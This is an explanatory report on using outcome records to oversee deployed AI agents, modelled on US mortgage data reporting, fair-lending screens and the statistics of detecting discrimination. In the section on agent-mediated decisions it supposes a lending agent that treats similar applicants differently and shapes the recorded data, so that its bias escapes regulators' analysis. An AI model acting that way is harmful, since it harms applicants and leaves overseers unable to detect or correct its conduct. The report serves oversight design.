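# Monitoring deployed AI agents through outcome data, with mortgage lending as the model

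## What mortgage lenders report and what a regulator can see in it

Under outcome reporting, an organization must give a regulator records of its decisions and their results, but not the model or rules that produced them. Mortgage lending in the United States is an old and unusually detailed example. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA), lenders report mortgage applications one by one. Each row of the data, or decision record, describes one application, the lender's decision and, if a loan followed, its price. Regulators search these records for signs that a lender has treated people worse because of a protected characteristic, a trait such as race or sex that the law forbids lenders to use in their decisions.

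The Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbid discrimination in mortgage lending; HMDA itself does not. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) describes HMDA's role as making lenders report data that regulators and plaintiffs can search for discriminatory patterns. This reporting duty continued as automated underwriting spread through the industry after the early 1990s, because the record of a denial looks much the same whether a person or a program made the decision. AI agents, systems that pursue a task over several steps, using tools and choosing their own actions, would be another large change in how lenders decide, and possibly a harder one to handle.

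### How a lender decides, and why the model stays out of view

An underwriting model estimates how likely a borrower is to fall behind on a loan, based on the histories of earlier borrowers. Most US lenders use such a model through an automated underwriting system, software that recommends whether to approve a mortgage application. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, by the Federal Reserve economists Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), describes the usual sequence. A would-be borrower contacts a lender or broker, who checks the person's credit score and stated income. The borrower then files a formal application with pay stubs, tax returns and account statements. Staff enter the information into the underwriting system, which scores the risk of default and checks whether the loan meets a particular programme's rules, such as a maximum loan size. A separate underwriting department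 makes the decision.

The most widely used system is Desktop Underwriter, which belongs to Fannie Mae, a government-controlled company that buys mortgages from lenders. Fannie Mae publishes the factors the software considers, including missed payments, credit card use and the borrower's equity, cash reserves and debts, but not the algorithm. Its regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, reviews the system every quarter for compliance with fair lending law, but everyone else can see only the published factors.

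Trade secrecy is not the only difficulty. Black and colleagues point out that the fair lending laws apply to institutions that provide credit directly to consumers, not to the vendors of credit scores. The company that answers to the regulator may therefore not own the model it relies on. There are also thousands of lenders, and many add their own requirements, called overlays, to those in the shared software.

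The software's recommendation does not bind the lender. The lender can still deny an application that passes because the appraisal comes in low or the applicant's income cannot be confirmed, and can approve one that does not pass if the applicant has a good explanation for an old credit problem. Bhutta and colleagues found that lenders denied applicants in every racial group more often than the software did. A regulator with a perfect copy of Desktop Underwriter would therefore still not know who got a loan. The outcome records capture the combined effect of the model, the overlays and the underwriter's judgement, which is what the applicant experiences.

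### From neighbourhood totals to single applications

The first version of HMDA could not have supported this kind of analysis. *Disclosure of Loan-Level HMDA Data* (2019), a policy document from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes the HMDA rules, traces the changes. From 1975, lenders had to keep a statement of their aggregate lending at their offices for the public to consult. The concern at the time was whether banks were serving the neighbourhoods around them. In 1980 Congress told the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a council of federal regulators, to combine the figures for all lenders by census tract and publish tables grouping tracts by income, racial make-up and age of housing.

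Those figures covered loans that lenders had made or bought. They left out applicants whom lenders had turned away, so nobody could use them to calculate denial rates or compare those rates between groups. Congress changed this in 1989 by requiring data on applications and on the race, sex and income of applicants. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the rules then, had lenders report each application separately. In October 1991 the FFIEC released the individual records to the public for the first time, without three fields that might have helped to identify people.

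The records showed race and income but still lacked credit scores and debts, so a lender accused of discrimination could always reply that the rejected applicants had been worse risks. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required lenders to report more data, and CFPB's *Home Mortgage Disclosure (Regulation C)* (2015) implemented that requirement. Since 2018, most records have included the applicant's age, credit score and debt-to-income ratio, the property's value and the result from the automated underwriting system. Regulators told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the added fields help them spot possible discrimination and decide which lenders to examine first, according to GAO's *Home Mortgage Disclosure Act* (2021).

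### One record, in two versions

The table shows part of an invented record for a woman who applied in March 2026 for a loan to buy a home. The middle column shows the data that the lender files and that regulators see. The right-hand column shows what would be released under the CFPB's policy.

| Field | Regulators' version | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Action taken | Denied | Denied |
| Denial reason | Unverifiable information | Unverifiable information |
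| Interest rate | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Income | $84,000 | $84,000 |
| Loan amount | $286,900 | $285,000 |
| Property value | $302,000 | $305,000 |
| Loan-to-value ratio | 95% | 95% |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 43% | 43% |
| Credit score | 662, with the name of the scoring model | Name of the scoring model only |
| Automated underwriting | Desktop Underwriter: approve, eligible | Desktop Underwriter |
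| Location | Street address, county, census tract | County, census tract |
| Demographics | Black, not Hispanic, female, aged 37 | Black, not Hispanic, female, aged 35–44 |
| Application and decision dates | 9 March and 20 April 2026 | Withheld |
| Loan identifier and loan officer's ID | Reported | Withheld |

In the actual file, most of this is numbers on a single line. Under the CFPB's *2026 FIG (Filing Instructions Guide)*, a 3 in the action field means the lender denied the application, a 4 means the applicant withdrew it, and a 5 means the lender closed the file as incomplete. The loan-to-value ratio compares the debt secured on the property with the property's value, and the debt-to-income ratio compares monthly debts with monthly income. The price fields are empty because this applicant got no loan. If the lender had approved her, the record would have shown the interest rate and,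 for most loans, the fees, any points she paid to lower the rate, and how far the annual cost was above a benchmark for low-risk borrowers. Analysts can therefore compare the prices that two groups of borrowers paid, as well as how often lenders turned each group away.

In this record, the software recommended approval, but the lender denied the application, saying it could not verify some information. There may be an innocent explanation, such as an employer who never returned a call. The lender may also have given up on this applicant's paperwork sooner than it would have on someone else's. The record doesn't show which happened. Bhutta and colleagues found that verification problems and incomplete applications were common among the reasons lenders gave for denying minority applicants whose recorded finances did not explain the denial. The regulator can use the loan identifier to find the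 application file and read it.

Readers of the public version cannot see the disagreement, because the CFPB withholds both the software's result and the credit score. The agency also rounds loan amounts and property values to the midpoint of a $10,000 band, groups ages into ranges, and gives exact debt-to-income ratios only from 36 percent to just under 50 percent. It makes these changes to protect privacy, since someone could identify a borrower by matching a row to other public records. Community groups, journalists and most academics therefore lack the two fields that bear most directly on the decision, and a gap they find in the public file deserves more caution than the same gap in the confidential one.

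Even the regulators' version has no field for cash reserves, time in the current job or how well the applicant documented her income. Race and sex can also be missing or wrong, because applicants may decline to state them.

### Who files and who may leave fields out

The current rule, eCFR's *Home Mortgage Disclosure (Regulation C)*, applies to lenders that have an office in a metropolitan area and that made at least 25 ordinary mortgages, or opened at least 200 lines of credit secured on homes, in each of the two preceding years. It covers banks and credit unions only if their assets also exceed a threshold, which the CFPB set at $59 million for data collected in 2026. The threshold doesn't apply to mortgage companies that take no deposits. For 2025, 4,782 institutions reported, according to FFIEC (2026). Anyone can download the public records for one lender or all of them, as CFPB's *2025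 HMDA Data on Mortgage Lending Now Available* explains.

Insured banks and credit unions that made fewer than 500 ordinary mortgages in each of the two preceding years may file a shorter record, unless they have done badly in examinations of how well they serve their communities. A parallel exemption covers lines of credit. The short record keeps the action taken, the loan amount, income, census tract and demographics. It may omit the credit score, the debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios, the denial reason, the interest rate and the underwriting result, which are nearly everything that would help explain a denial. GAO calculated that these exemptions removed only 3 percent of the new data nationally for 2018 and 2019, but an individual small lender's new data can be missing entirely. GAO also noted that regulators need to know which loans are lines of credit to check that a lender qualifies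 for the exemption, yet an exempt lender may leave that field blank.

The size below which a lender is exempt from reporting is still disputed. The CFPB raised the minimum from 25 mortgages to 100 in 2020, and a federal court threw out the change in 2022. In February 2026 the trade group America's Credit Unions asked for 500, complaining in *Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (Regulation C)* (2026) that staff reconcile dozens of data points across several systems for little benefit. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition, which campaigns for fair lending, replied in March. By its count, a minimum of 50 loans would remove a quarter of the lenders that now report, and a minimum of 200 almost half (NCRC, 2026). These are shares of lenders, not loans, so the national data would shrink by much less. But the law exists partly to check individual lenders, and a lender that stops reporting escapes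 that check. Also in March, a presidential order, the Federal Register's *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* (2026), told the CFPB to consider a higher asset threshold for smaller banks.

NCRC cites the CFPB's 2023 review, which put the ongoing cost of reporting at 47 cents per application for large, complex lenders and $42 for small, simple ones, in 2018 dollars. A similar duty in another industry should also cost small firms more per record, because much of the cost of running a reporting system is fixed.

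The data also arrive late. Most lenders file once a year, by 1 March, so a denial in January 2026 may not reach the regulator for fourteen months. Only lenders with at least 60,000 loans and applications a year file quarterly.

### Why tables of totals would not do

The FFIEC still publishes summary tables, but it makes them from the individual records. If lenders sent only the tables, regulators would lose most of what they can now test. Two invented lenders show why. Each receives 1,000 applications from White applicants and denies 80, and each receives 1,000 from Black applicants and denies 140. A table of totals would be identical for both. The records add the credit scores:

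| Denials | White, higher score | White, lower score | Black, higher score | Black, lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 40 of 800 (5%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 20 of 400 (5%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |
| Lender B | 40 of 800 (5%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 88 of 800 (11%) | 52 of 200 (26%) |

The raw gap, the difference between two groups' outcome rates before any adjustment, is six percentage points at both lenders. The residual gap is what remains after the analyst adjusts for recorded, legitimate factors, here by comparing people with similar scores. At Lender A it is zero, and at Lender B it is still six points in both columns. Only Lender B gives an examiner much reason to look further into how it treats similar applicants.

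With individual records, an analyst can choose the comparison after the data are collected and change it when a lender objects. A table split by race and credit score would be enough for this example, but the next question would need another split. Using ten bands for credit score, five for each of the two ratios and ten for income makes 2,500 cells for every racial group, and most would be empty for a lender with 2,000 applications. Someone would also have to choose the bands in advance, and a lender that chose them would be setting its own test. Individual records also let the regulator trace a result back to individual files, which is impossible with totals.

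Bhutta and colleagues analysed confidential data on nearly nine million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders denied about 18 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of White applicants, a gap of about nine points before the rates are rounded. Controlling for the underwriting software's recommendation reduced the gap to 4.3 points. Adding credit score, the two ratios, income, loan size, location, the lender's identity and a few other factors reduced it to 2. With only the fields that existed before 2018, the economists could explain little of the gap. Someone running the same analysis on the older records would have judged lenders' conduct far more harshly and had no way to discover the error.

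### What a gap can be evidence of

US law recognises two forms of discrimination, and lenders' records provide different evidence about each. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. An underwriter does this by accepting a White applicant's explanation for a late payment but rejecting the same explanation from a Black applicant, whether from dislike or from a belief about the group's average risk. Disparate impact arises when a neutral rule harms one group more and lacks sufficient justification. For example, a lender might refuse every loan below $150,000. The rule doesn't mention race, but it may exclude more Black than White buyers if Black buyers are shopping in cheaper neighbourhoods. The dispute would then be about whether the lender has a good enough business reason for the rule. Courts have consistently read the Equal Credit Opportunity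 Act as covering disparate impact, although the CFPB has recently removed it from the regulation under that act.

A residual gap is mainly evidence about disparate treatment, because it is a difference between people who look alike on paper. Even then, it is weak evidence until someone has ruled out differences that the record omits. It can also understate disparate impact. For example, if the unfair rule is itself about credit scores, adjusting for credit scores will remove the rule's effect from the gap.

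Removing race from the inputs does not remove the problem either. The government-backed underwriting systems are not allowed to use race, or stand-ins for it such as postcode. Yet Bhutta and colleagues calculate that if lenders had followed the software's recommendations, the raw denial rate would still have been about nine percentage points higher for Black applicants than for White applicants. They did not examine whether each factor in the software is justified, which is a question of disparate impact.

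### When the decision-maker is an agent

The developer is the company that builds a model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it on the people affected. In mortgage lending, Fannie Mae is the developer of Desktop Underwriter, and a bank that runs applications through it is a deployer. HMDA makes the bank responsible for reporting.

An agent-mediated decision is a decision about a person that an AI agent makes, or that its actions shape before a human signs off. Suppose the lender in the invented record had given the paperwork to an agent. The agent reads the application, decides which documents to request, writes to the employer, corrects the income figure, reruns the underwriting software and drafts a summary. The underwriter reads the summary and denies the loan. Formally, a human made the decision, but the phrase "unverifiable information" may mean only that the agent stopped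 after one unanswered email.

HMDA data would include that denial like any other, which is the appeal of the method, but would not record the agent. Under the eCFR definition, the automated underwriting field covers only tools developed by the bodies that insure, guarantee or package mortgages for investors, so it excludes a lender's own model or an agent bought from a software company.

An agent also doesn't behave much like the software that HMDA was expanded to capture. Desktop Underwriter applies a fixed function, so two applicants with the same inputs get the same answer. An agent chooses its steps as it goes and may take different ones for two people whose files look alike. It also helps produce the data. If it seeks proof of overtime pay for one applicant but not for another, the second will have a lower recorded income and a higher debt-to-income ratio, and an analyst who adjusts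 for those figures will conclude that the lender treated the two alike. Human loan officers can do this too. Bhutta and colleagues compared the incomes that home buyers gave in a survey with the incomes in their records and found no sign that lenders understated minority buyers' incomes more often, but that result may not hold for agents.

Some of an agent's work would happen before any record exists. An agent that answers a first enquiry can encourage one person to apply and give another the impression that applying is pointless. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Executive order seeks to promote mortgage lending by community and smaller banks* (2026) notes that lenders do not report enquiries under HMDA today, although they report requests under certain formal preapproval programmes.

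Regulators often have less outcome data to work with outside lending. Black and colleagues observe that federal enforcement against hiring discrimination depends almost entirely on individual complaints, and a rejected candidate seldom knows how an employer treated the others. An agent that screens job applicants or prospective tenants could turn away thousands of people before any of them had grounds for a complaint. Outcome records could in principle reveal the pattern sooner, as they can for mortgages. Can the same method work when an agent makes the decisions, and what would the records have to contain?

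## Screen the records for gaps worth investigating

A full statistical examination of a mortgage lender takes both the regulator and the lender a lot of work, because someone has to collect underwriting details from the loan files. Regulators therefore first use the HMDA records they already hold to decide where that work is worth doing. *Anatomy of a Fair-Lending Exam* (Calem and Longhofer, 2000) describes how the Federal Reserve did this for the banks it supervised, in a procedure its staff called "step one". It draws on *Using HMDA Data as a Regulatory Screen for Fair Lending Compliance* (Avery, Beeson and Calem, 1997).

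A screen can flag a lender that has done nothing wrong or miss one that discriminates. Examiners will usually discover the first kind of mistake when they review the lender's files, but the second may never come to light if they never visit the lender.

### Matching each application with similar ones

The Federal Reserve's program first sorted a lender's applications by type of loan. It separated home purchases from refinancing, and ordinary loans from those backed by the Federal Housing Administration or the Department of Veterans Affairs, and it put home improvement loans in their own category. It then divided each type by metropolitan area, the quarter in which the lender made its decision, whether one person or several had applied, and race.

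Within these groups, it matched each minority application with every non-minority application that had a similar income and loan amount. It then compared the decision on the minority application with the average decision on its matches. Suppose a lender decided five applications from minority couples for ordinary home-purchase loans in one city in one quarter:

| Minority application | Decision | Matched White applications | Denial rate among matches | Difference |
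|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Denied | 5 | 20% | +80 points |
| 2 | Approved | 10 | 10% | −10 points |
| 3 | Approved | 10 | 20% | −20 points |
| 4 | Approved | 4 | 0% | 0 points |
| 5 | Denied | None | – | Left out |

The average difference is 12.5 percentage points. The lender denied one of the four matched applicants (25%), but at the rates it denied similar White applicants, the expected number was 0.5 (12.5%). Four applications are far too few to support a conclusion, so the program averaged the differences over all matched minority applications for each product, and separately for each product in each market.

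The lender denied the fifth application, but it drops out because nobody comparable applied. A screen built today could also match on the credit scores and debt-to-income ratios that lenders now report. Each added condition would make the paired applicants more alike but leave more minority applicants without a match.

### Deciding which gaps to pursue

To qualify for closer study, a gap normally had to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. It also had to be big enough to matter. Calem and Longhofer note that differences in credit history or loan-to-value ratio could often explain all of a small gap. Such a gap would reflect omitted-variable bias, the error from leaving out a factor that affects the decision and differs between the groups.

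The remaining choices depended on judgement. If a bank lent in many cities and showed a significant gap in only one, the gap might be due to chance, or one loan officer in that city might be discriminating. Examiners considered whether the bank made its decisions centrally, which would make a local problem less likely. They also needed enough approvals and denials, and enough applicants from each group, for a later regression, which sometimes required pooling cities or years. They avoided categories that mixed unlike products, such as home improvement, which could include both unsecured loans and lines of credit secured on the house. When several gaps qualified, examiners favoured the largest gaps and the best samples, and considered complaints and earlier examinations.

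The Federal Reserve drew no conclusions from step one alone. In the examination that Calem and Longhofer follow, an innocent explanation eventually emerged from the loan files. Even after a clean result, examiners could still use the matched pairs to choose files to read.

Current procedures follow the same basic order. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, screens mortgage data every year, according to its *Fair Lending* (2023). Examiners combine the results with a separate risk assessment of each bank to choose "focal points". A focal point is a combination of product, market, decision centre, period, group and outcome, such as refinancing denials for Hispanic applicants in one city last year. Before relying on the data, examiners check a sample of records against the loan files.

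The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, a manual that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and three other regulators have shared since 2009, lists warning signs besides denial rates, such as slower processing of minority applications and a higher share of them withdrawn or left incomplete. Warning signs outside the HMDA data include vague underwriting criteria, frequent exceptions to the rules and pay that rewards loan officers for volume. These help where data is scarce, and they may reveal how discrimination could be happening.

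Regulators have considerably changed what they do once a lender is on the list. In July 2025 the OCC told examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, though OCC's *Fair Lending* (2025) says it still analyses HMDA data for disparate treatment. Bloomberg Law's *OCC Pauses Fair Lending Exams Even as It Probes 'Debanking'* (2025) reported that in October the agency deferred all fair lending examinations until the end of January 2026. The CFPB now concentrates on cases with direct evidence of intentional racial discrimination and identified victims, according to CFPB's *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau 2024*. This is much stricter than the Federal Reserve's refusal to rely on step one alone. A screen finds patterns in groups of decisions, so it will seldom turn up direct evidence of intent.

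### Finding applications that never arrived

A comparison of denial rates covers only people who applied. A lender that has no branches near Black neighbourhoods and never advertises in them may get a handful of applications from Black borrowers, approve them all and pass the screen. Redlining means giving people unequal access to credit, or unequal terms, because of the race or other protected characteristics of the people who live in an area. Regulators look for it by comparing where a lender's applications and loans come from with where its peers' come from.

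The analyst first defines the bank's market. The OCC warns that the area in which a bank is assessed under the Community Reinvestment Act, the law on serving local communities, may be too small, because the market also includes places where the bank could reasonably have been expected to lend. The analyst then separates minority census tracts from the rest, usually at 50 percent minority population, and checks that people in the minority tracts want mortgages. A neglected minority neighbourhood may go unnoticed when it is counted as part of a larger low-income district that the bank serves well, but be noticeable when the analyst groups it with a neglected middle-income minority neighbourhood next door.

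Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications in a metropolitan area, 60 of them (6 percent) from mostly minority tracts. If the share for all other lenders there is 15 percent, this lender is 90 applications short. If the analyst compares it only with lenders that received between half and twice as many applications, and their share is 8 percent, the shortfall is 20. Chance is unlikely to explain either shortfall, but the larger one looks like avoidance, and the smaller one might be due to the locations of a few branches.

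FindKnowDo's *OCC Drops "Disparate Impact" Oversight* describes banks' complaint that examiners compared them with "peers" that were much larger or had been in the market much longer. Peer comparison can also be too lenient, because if every lender in a city avoids the same neighbourhoods, none of them will look unusual.

A CFPB case against Townstone Financial, a Chicago mortgage company, shows that a shortfall proves little by itself. According to the company's lawyer, Steve Simpson, in CFPB's *Consumer Advisory Board Meeting* (2025), a "redlining screen" showed that Townstone had too few minority applicants compared with other Chicago lenders. The bureau then searched 79 hours of the company's radio show and podcast, and built its case on five remarks that it thought might discourage Black applicants. It sued in 2020, and Townstone settled in 2024 for $100,000. Simpson said that the bureau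 never found evidence of actual discrimination, and asked whether it was illegal to be below average. The bureau's new leadership tried to undo the settlement in 2025, but the court refused.

Simpson is right that some lenders will always be below average. A redlining screen must therefore flag only shortfalls well beyond ordinary variation, and examiners then need other evidence, such as branch locations and marketing plans, to explain them. The CFPB has also reduced the legal scope for such cases. Its leaders told staff in April 2025 not to pursue redlining on statistical evidence alone, and a rule in force since July 2026 narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains.

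### Measuring the size of a gap, and the role of chance

Suppose Lender C receives applications from 400 minority and 1,600 White applicants. It denies 72 of the minority applicants (18 percent) and 192 of the White applicants (12 percent), a gap of six percentage points.

To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the analyst calculates its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by luck:

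√(0.18 × 0.82 / 400 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 1,600) = 0.021, or 2.1 points

Dividing the gap by its unrounded standard error gives a z-score of about 2.9. If the lender's true denial rates were equal, a gap this large against minority applicants would occur about twice in a thousand tries. Lender C's z-score is well above the threshold of about 1.64 for a 5 percent test of gaps in that direction alone.

The adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's rate of favourable outcomes by the other's, gives a different impression. Lender C approved 82 percent of minority applicants and 88 percent of White applicants, a ratio of 0.93. Under the four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring and promotion, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Lender C would pass even if it denied 29 percent of its minority applicants, well over twice the 12 percent denial rate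 for White applicants.

The rule works this way because most mortgage applicants are approved. If an employer hires 10 percent of White applicants and 7 percent of Black applicants, the gap is only three points, but the ratio is 0.70, which fails. Anyone applying the rule to a new kind of decision should first calculate how large a gap it would allow at realistic approval rates. The ratio also depends on which outcome is compared. Lender C's denial ratio of 1.5 sounds much worse than its approval ratio of 0.93, but both describe the same decisions.

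For interest rates, fees and waiting times, which neither ratio suits, analysts can use the standardised mean difference. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. If minority borrowers pay 6.6 percent on average, White borrowers pay 6.5 percent, and rates have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the result is 0.25. By a common rule of thumb in the social sciences, that is a small difference. On a $300,000 loan, it is about $300 a year in interest. Analysts can use the measure to compare gaps in different units, but they should also look at each gap in its original units.

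None of these measures of size takes account of the number of applicants. Here is Lender C beside two others:

| | Minority applicants denied | White applicants denied | Gap | z-score | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender C | 72 of 400 (18%) | 192 of 1,600 (12%) | 6 points | 2.9 | 0.93 |
| Lender D | 9 of 50 (18%) | 24 of 200 (12%) | 6 points | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| Lender E | 5,000 of 40,000 (12.5%) | 19,200 of 160,000 (12%) | 0.5 points | 2.7 | 0.99 |

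A screen based on significance alone would flag Lender E for a gap of half a point but not Lender D, whose gap is twelve times as large. This is why the Federal Reserve looked at both significance and size.

Lender D's result does not rule out a real gap. The power of a test is the chance that it will detect a gap that exists. If the true gap is six points, a test at the 5 percent significance level has a power of about 89 percent for a lender of C's size and about 26 percent for a lender of D's size. A yearly test would therefore miss the gap at a lender of D's size in roughly three years out of four.

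### Testing thousands of lenders at once

Suppose an analyst runs one test at the 5 percent significance level on each of the 4,782 institutions that FFIEC counted for 2025. Even if no lender discriminated and the groups' applications were alike in every other way, about 5 percent of the lenders, or 239, would show a significant gap against minority applicants.

In practice, each lender would face several tests. Four minority groups and three products would mean 12 tests per lender and nearly 2,900 false alarms across all lenders. If the tests were independent, 46 percent of innocent lenders would have at least one false alarm. An analyst who picks out a lender's worst gap and reports its significance as if it were the only one tested will therefore often flag an innocent lender.

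Stricter rules reduce the false alarms but also miss more real cases. To see by how much, suppose all 4,782 lenders are the size of Lender C, 200 of them have a true gap of six points, and the rest have none. On average, the results would be:

| Rule | Real gaps found, of 200 | Real gaps missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% test, one year | 178 | 22 | 229 |
| 5% divided by the number of tests | 17 | 183 | Almost none |
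| False-discovery rate held to 10% | 105 | 95 | 11 |
| 5% test passed in two successive years | 159 | 41 | 11 |

The simple test finds most of the real gaps, but more than half of the lenders on its list are false alarms. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, makes even one false alarm unlikely. It might suit a regulator who planned to publish the names, but it misses more than nine in ten of the lenders with real gaps, so it is a poor way to choose whom to examine.

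False-discovery control is a compromise that limits the share of flagged lenders that are on the list by chance. In the usual procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, the analyst ranks the lenders by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. For a 10 percent limit, the analyst compares the smallest p-value with 10 percent × 1/4,782, the next with 10 percent × 2/4,782, and so on, then flags every lender down to the last one whose p-value is below its threshold. In the example, about one flagged lender in ten is a false alarm, but the list leaves out nearly half of the real cases. An agency with enough examiners might accept a limit of 30 percent to find more of the real cases.

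These corrections account only for chance. If a lender's minority applicants had lower credit scores, the resulting gap would be statistically real and could remain significant after every correction.

### Small lenders and repeated years

Another remedy is shrinkage, in which the analyst pulls each lender's estimated gap towards the industry average, and pulls harder when the lender has few applications. Suppose true gaps average two points across lenders, with a standard deviation of two points. Lender C's estimate falls from 6 points to 3.9, and Lender D's falls to 2.4. This stops small lenders whose gaps are extreme by chance from filling both ends of the ranking. But a small lender that does discriminate will also look ordinary until it has more data. Ranking lenders by distance from the average also treats whatever is normal in the industry as acceptable.

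Regulators also set a minimum sample size: under the interagency procedures, examiners should not test for racial discrimination in underwriting at a decision centre with fewer than five denials of minority applicants. At a denial rate of 18 percent, a centre would need about 28 minority applicants to expect five denials. The rule avoids comparisons with too few denials to be useful, but it also exempts lenders from the test if they attract few minority applicants, including any lenders that have driven them away.

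The minimum has exceptions, and one of them shows that a few cases can be strong evidence. The procedures describe a lender that approves almost all of 100 applicants in the comparison group and denies all four minority applicants. If it approved 98 of the 100, it denied six applicants in total, and the probability that all four minority applicants would be among those six by chance is about three in a million. An exact calculation like this works for very small groups, where the z-score is unreliable, so a screen can run it before discarding a lender for having too few records.

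Waiting for a second year is the most effective rule in the table, but it uses twice as much data and delays action by a year. A loan officer who discriminated for six months and then left would probably escape detection. For lenders of D's size, requiring two significant years in a row reduces the chance of detection from 26 percent to about 7 percent. Combining the two years into one test instead raises it to about 42 percent. Combining is therefore better for small lenders, provided they haven't changed how they make decisions during that time. That condition may be hard to meet with AI agents, since a deployer could replace the underlying model several times in two years.

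Analysts could also pool lenders that use the same system. Suppose 40 lenders of D's size use one company's agent to handle their paperwork, and each denies minority applicants three percentage points more often than White applicants. The z-score at any one lender would be about 0.5, so screening lenders individually would miss the gap. Averaging the 40 within-lender gaps gives a z-score of about 3.4. Analysts could do this only if the records showed which lenders used the agent.

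## Check whether missing information about applicants explains the gap

Lender C's six-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But its minority and White applicants may have differed in some way that matters to a lender and that the records leave out. Collecting more records will not settle this, because they would lack the same information.

### How a missing factor distorts a gap

Suppose a lender denies 60 percent of applicants who have had a recent bankruptcy and 5 percent of everyone else, whatever their race. Among its minority applicants, 20 percent have had a recent bankruptcy. Among its White applicants, 8 percent have. The denial rates are:

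Minority: 0.20 × 60% + 0.80 × 5% = 16%

White: 0.08 × 60% + 0.92 × 5% = 9.4%

The gap is 6.6 percentage points, although the lender treated everyone alike. HMDA records have no field for bankruptcy, so an analyst would see the gap but not its cause.

To get a general formula, write both denial rates in the same terms. Let *b* be the denial rate for White applicants without a bankruptcy, and *e* the amount that a bankruptcy adds to the chance of denial (here 55 points). Let *t* be the true effect of group membership, meaning the extra chance of denial that a minority applicant faces compared with a White applicant who has the same history. Then:

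Minority denial rate = *b* + *t* + *e* × (minority share with a bankruptcy)

White denial rate = *b* + *e* × (White share with a bankruptcy)

Gap = *t* + *e* × (difference between the two shares)

The last term is the omitted-variable bias. In the example, *t* is zero and the bias is 0.55 × 0.12 = 0.066, which is the whole gap. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, describe the bias as the missing factor's "impact times its imbalance". There is no bias if the factor is equally common in both groups, however many applications it decides, or if the lender ignores it, however much the groups differ.

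The bias can also hide discrimination. Suppose that 15 percent of White applicants and 5 percent of minority applicants have had a bankruptcy, and that the lender denies minority applicants 5.5 points more often than White applicants with the same history. The lender then denies 13.25 percent of each group, so the raw gap is zero and the lender passes the screen.

The national data show a milder case. Bhutta and colleagues found that lenders denied Asian applicants 1.2 percentage points more often than White applicants. After the economists adjusted for the underwriting software's recommendation, the gap grew to 2.1 points. Asian applicants had higher credit scores on average, so the raw comparison made lenders look more even-handed than they were. A regulator that adjusts only the gaps its screen flags will miss cases like this.

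A missing factor biases the comparison only to the extent that it still differs between the groups after the analyst has adjusted for other factors. A bankruptcy lowers a credit score, so comparing applicants with equal scores already accounts for part of its effect. If 11 percent of minority applicants and 9 percent of White applicants with equal scores have had a bankruptcy, and a bankruptcy adds 30 percentage points to the chance of denial, leaving it out biases the estimated gap in denial rates by only 0.6 points. A lender that objects to a missing factor therefore needs to show that the factor still differs between minority and White applicants with similar records.

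The formula also assumes that the lender penalises a bankruptcy equally in both groups. If it penalises White applicants less, the difference in treatment affects only applicants with a bankruptcy, and a single average across all applicants understates how large it is for them.

### The Boston study and its critics

The HMDA records released in 1991 showed that lenders denied Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as White applicants. Lenders attributed the gap to facts missing from the records, so the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston decided to collect them. For *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (1992), Munnell, Browne and colleagues asked 131 lenders for 38 more facts about each application. The study covered every Black and Hispanic applicant for an ordinary mortgage in the Boston area in 1990 and a random sample of 3,300 White applicants.

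The 38 items came from conversations with lenders and underwriters about what they considered. They included liquid assets, late payments, self-employment and years in the job. Sixteen lenders estimated the time and cost of answering, which averaged about an hour and $30 per application, or about $135,000 for the whole survey. After the economists removed withdrawn applications, refinancings and incomplete records, 3,062 applications remained. Lenders had denied 28 percent of the minority applicants and 10 percent of the White applicants.

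The added information explained much of the 18-point gap. In the version published in an economics journal in 1996, just over 8 points remained, according to a summary by the Boston Fed (2020). Lenders would have denied an estimated 20 percent of White applicants with the minority applicants' characteristics, compared with the 28 percent of minority applicants they actually denied. The 1992 version instead estimated that lenders would have denied 17 percent of minority applicants with White applicants' characteristics, compared with 11 percent of White applicants, a gap of 6 points. This gap is smaller because applicants with stronger finances are further from the point of denial, so race is less likely to change the decision. Any report of an adjusted gap should therefore state whose characteristics it assumes.

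Munnell and colleagues also found that the gap arose among applicants with flawed credentials. Lenders approved 97 percent of minority applicants with unblemished credentials, so a comparison limited to spotless applications would have shown almost no gap. But more than four in five applicants had some flaw, and lenders seemed more willing to overlook flaws in White applicants. Denied minority applicants also had worse finances on average than denied White applicants, so most individual denials looked defensible. The economists concluded that examiners would struggle to prove such a bias at a single lender, particularly one with few minority applicants.

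Critics first questioned the data. According to Reason's *Regulation* (1994), David Horne of the Federal Reserve Board reported that examiners had found errors in 58 percent of the applications that lenders denied but the Boston model predicted they would approve. Some applicants counted as denied had simply been too well off for a special affordable-housing programme. Day and Liebowitz (1998), in *Mortgage Lending to Minorities*, concluded that the evidence of discrimination disappeared once they removed the worst irregularities.

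Errors like these work like an omitted factor, because if the file misstates some people's credit histories, adjusting for credit history removes only part of its effect. But the 58 percent figure covers only applications on which the model and the lender disagreed, where errors should be most common. It doesn't show how accurate the other records were, or how much the errors changed the estimate.

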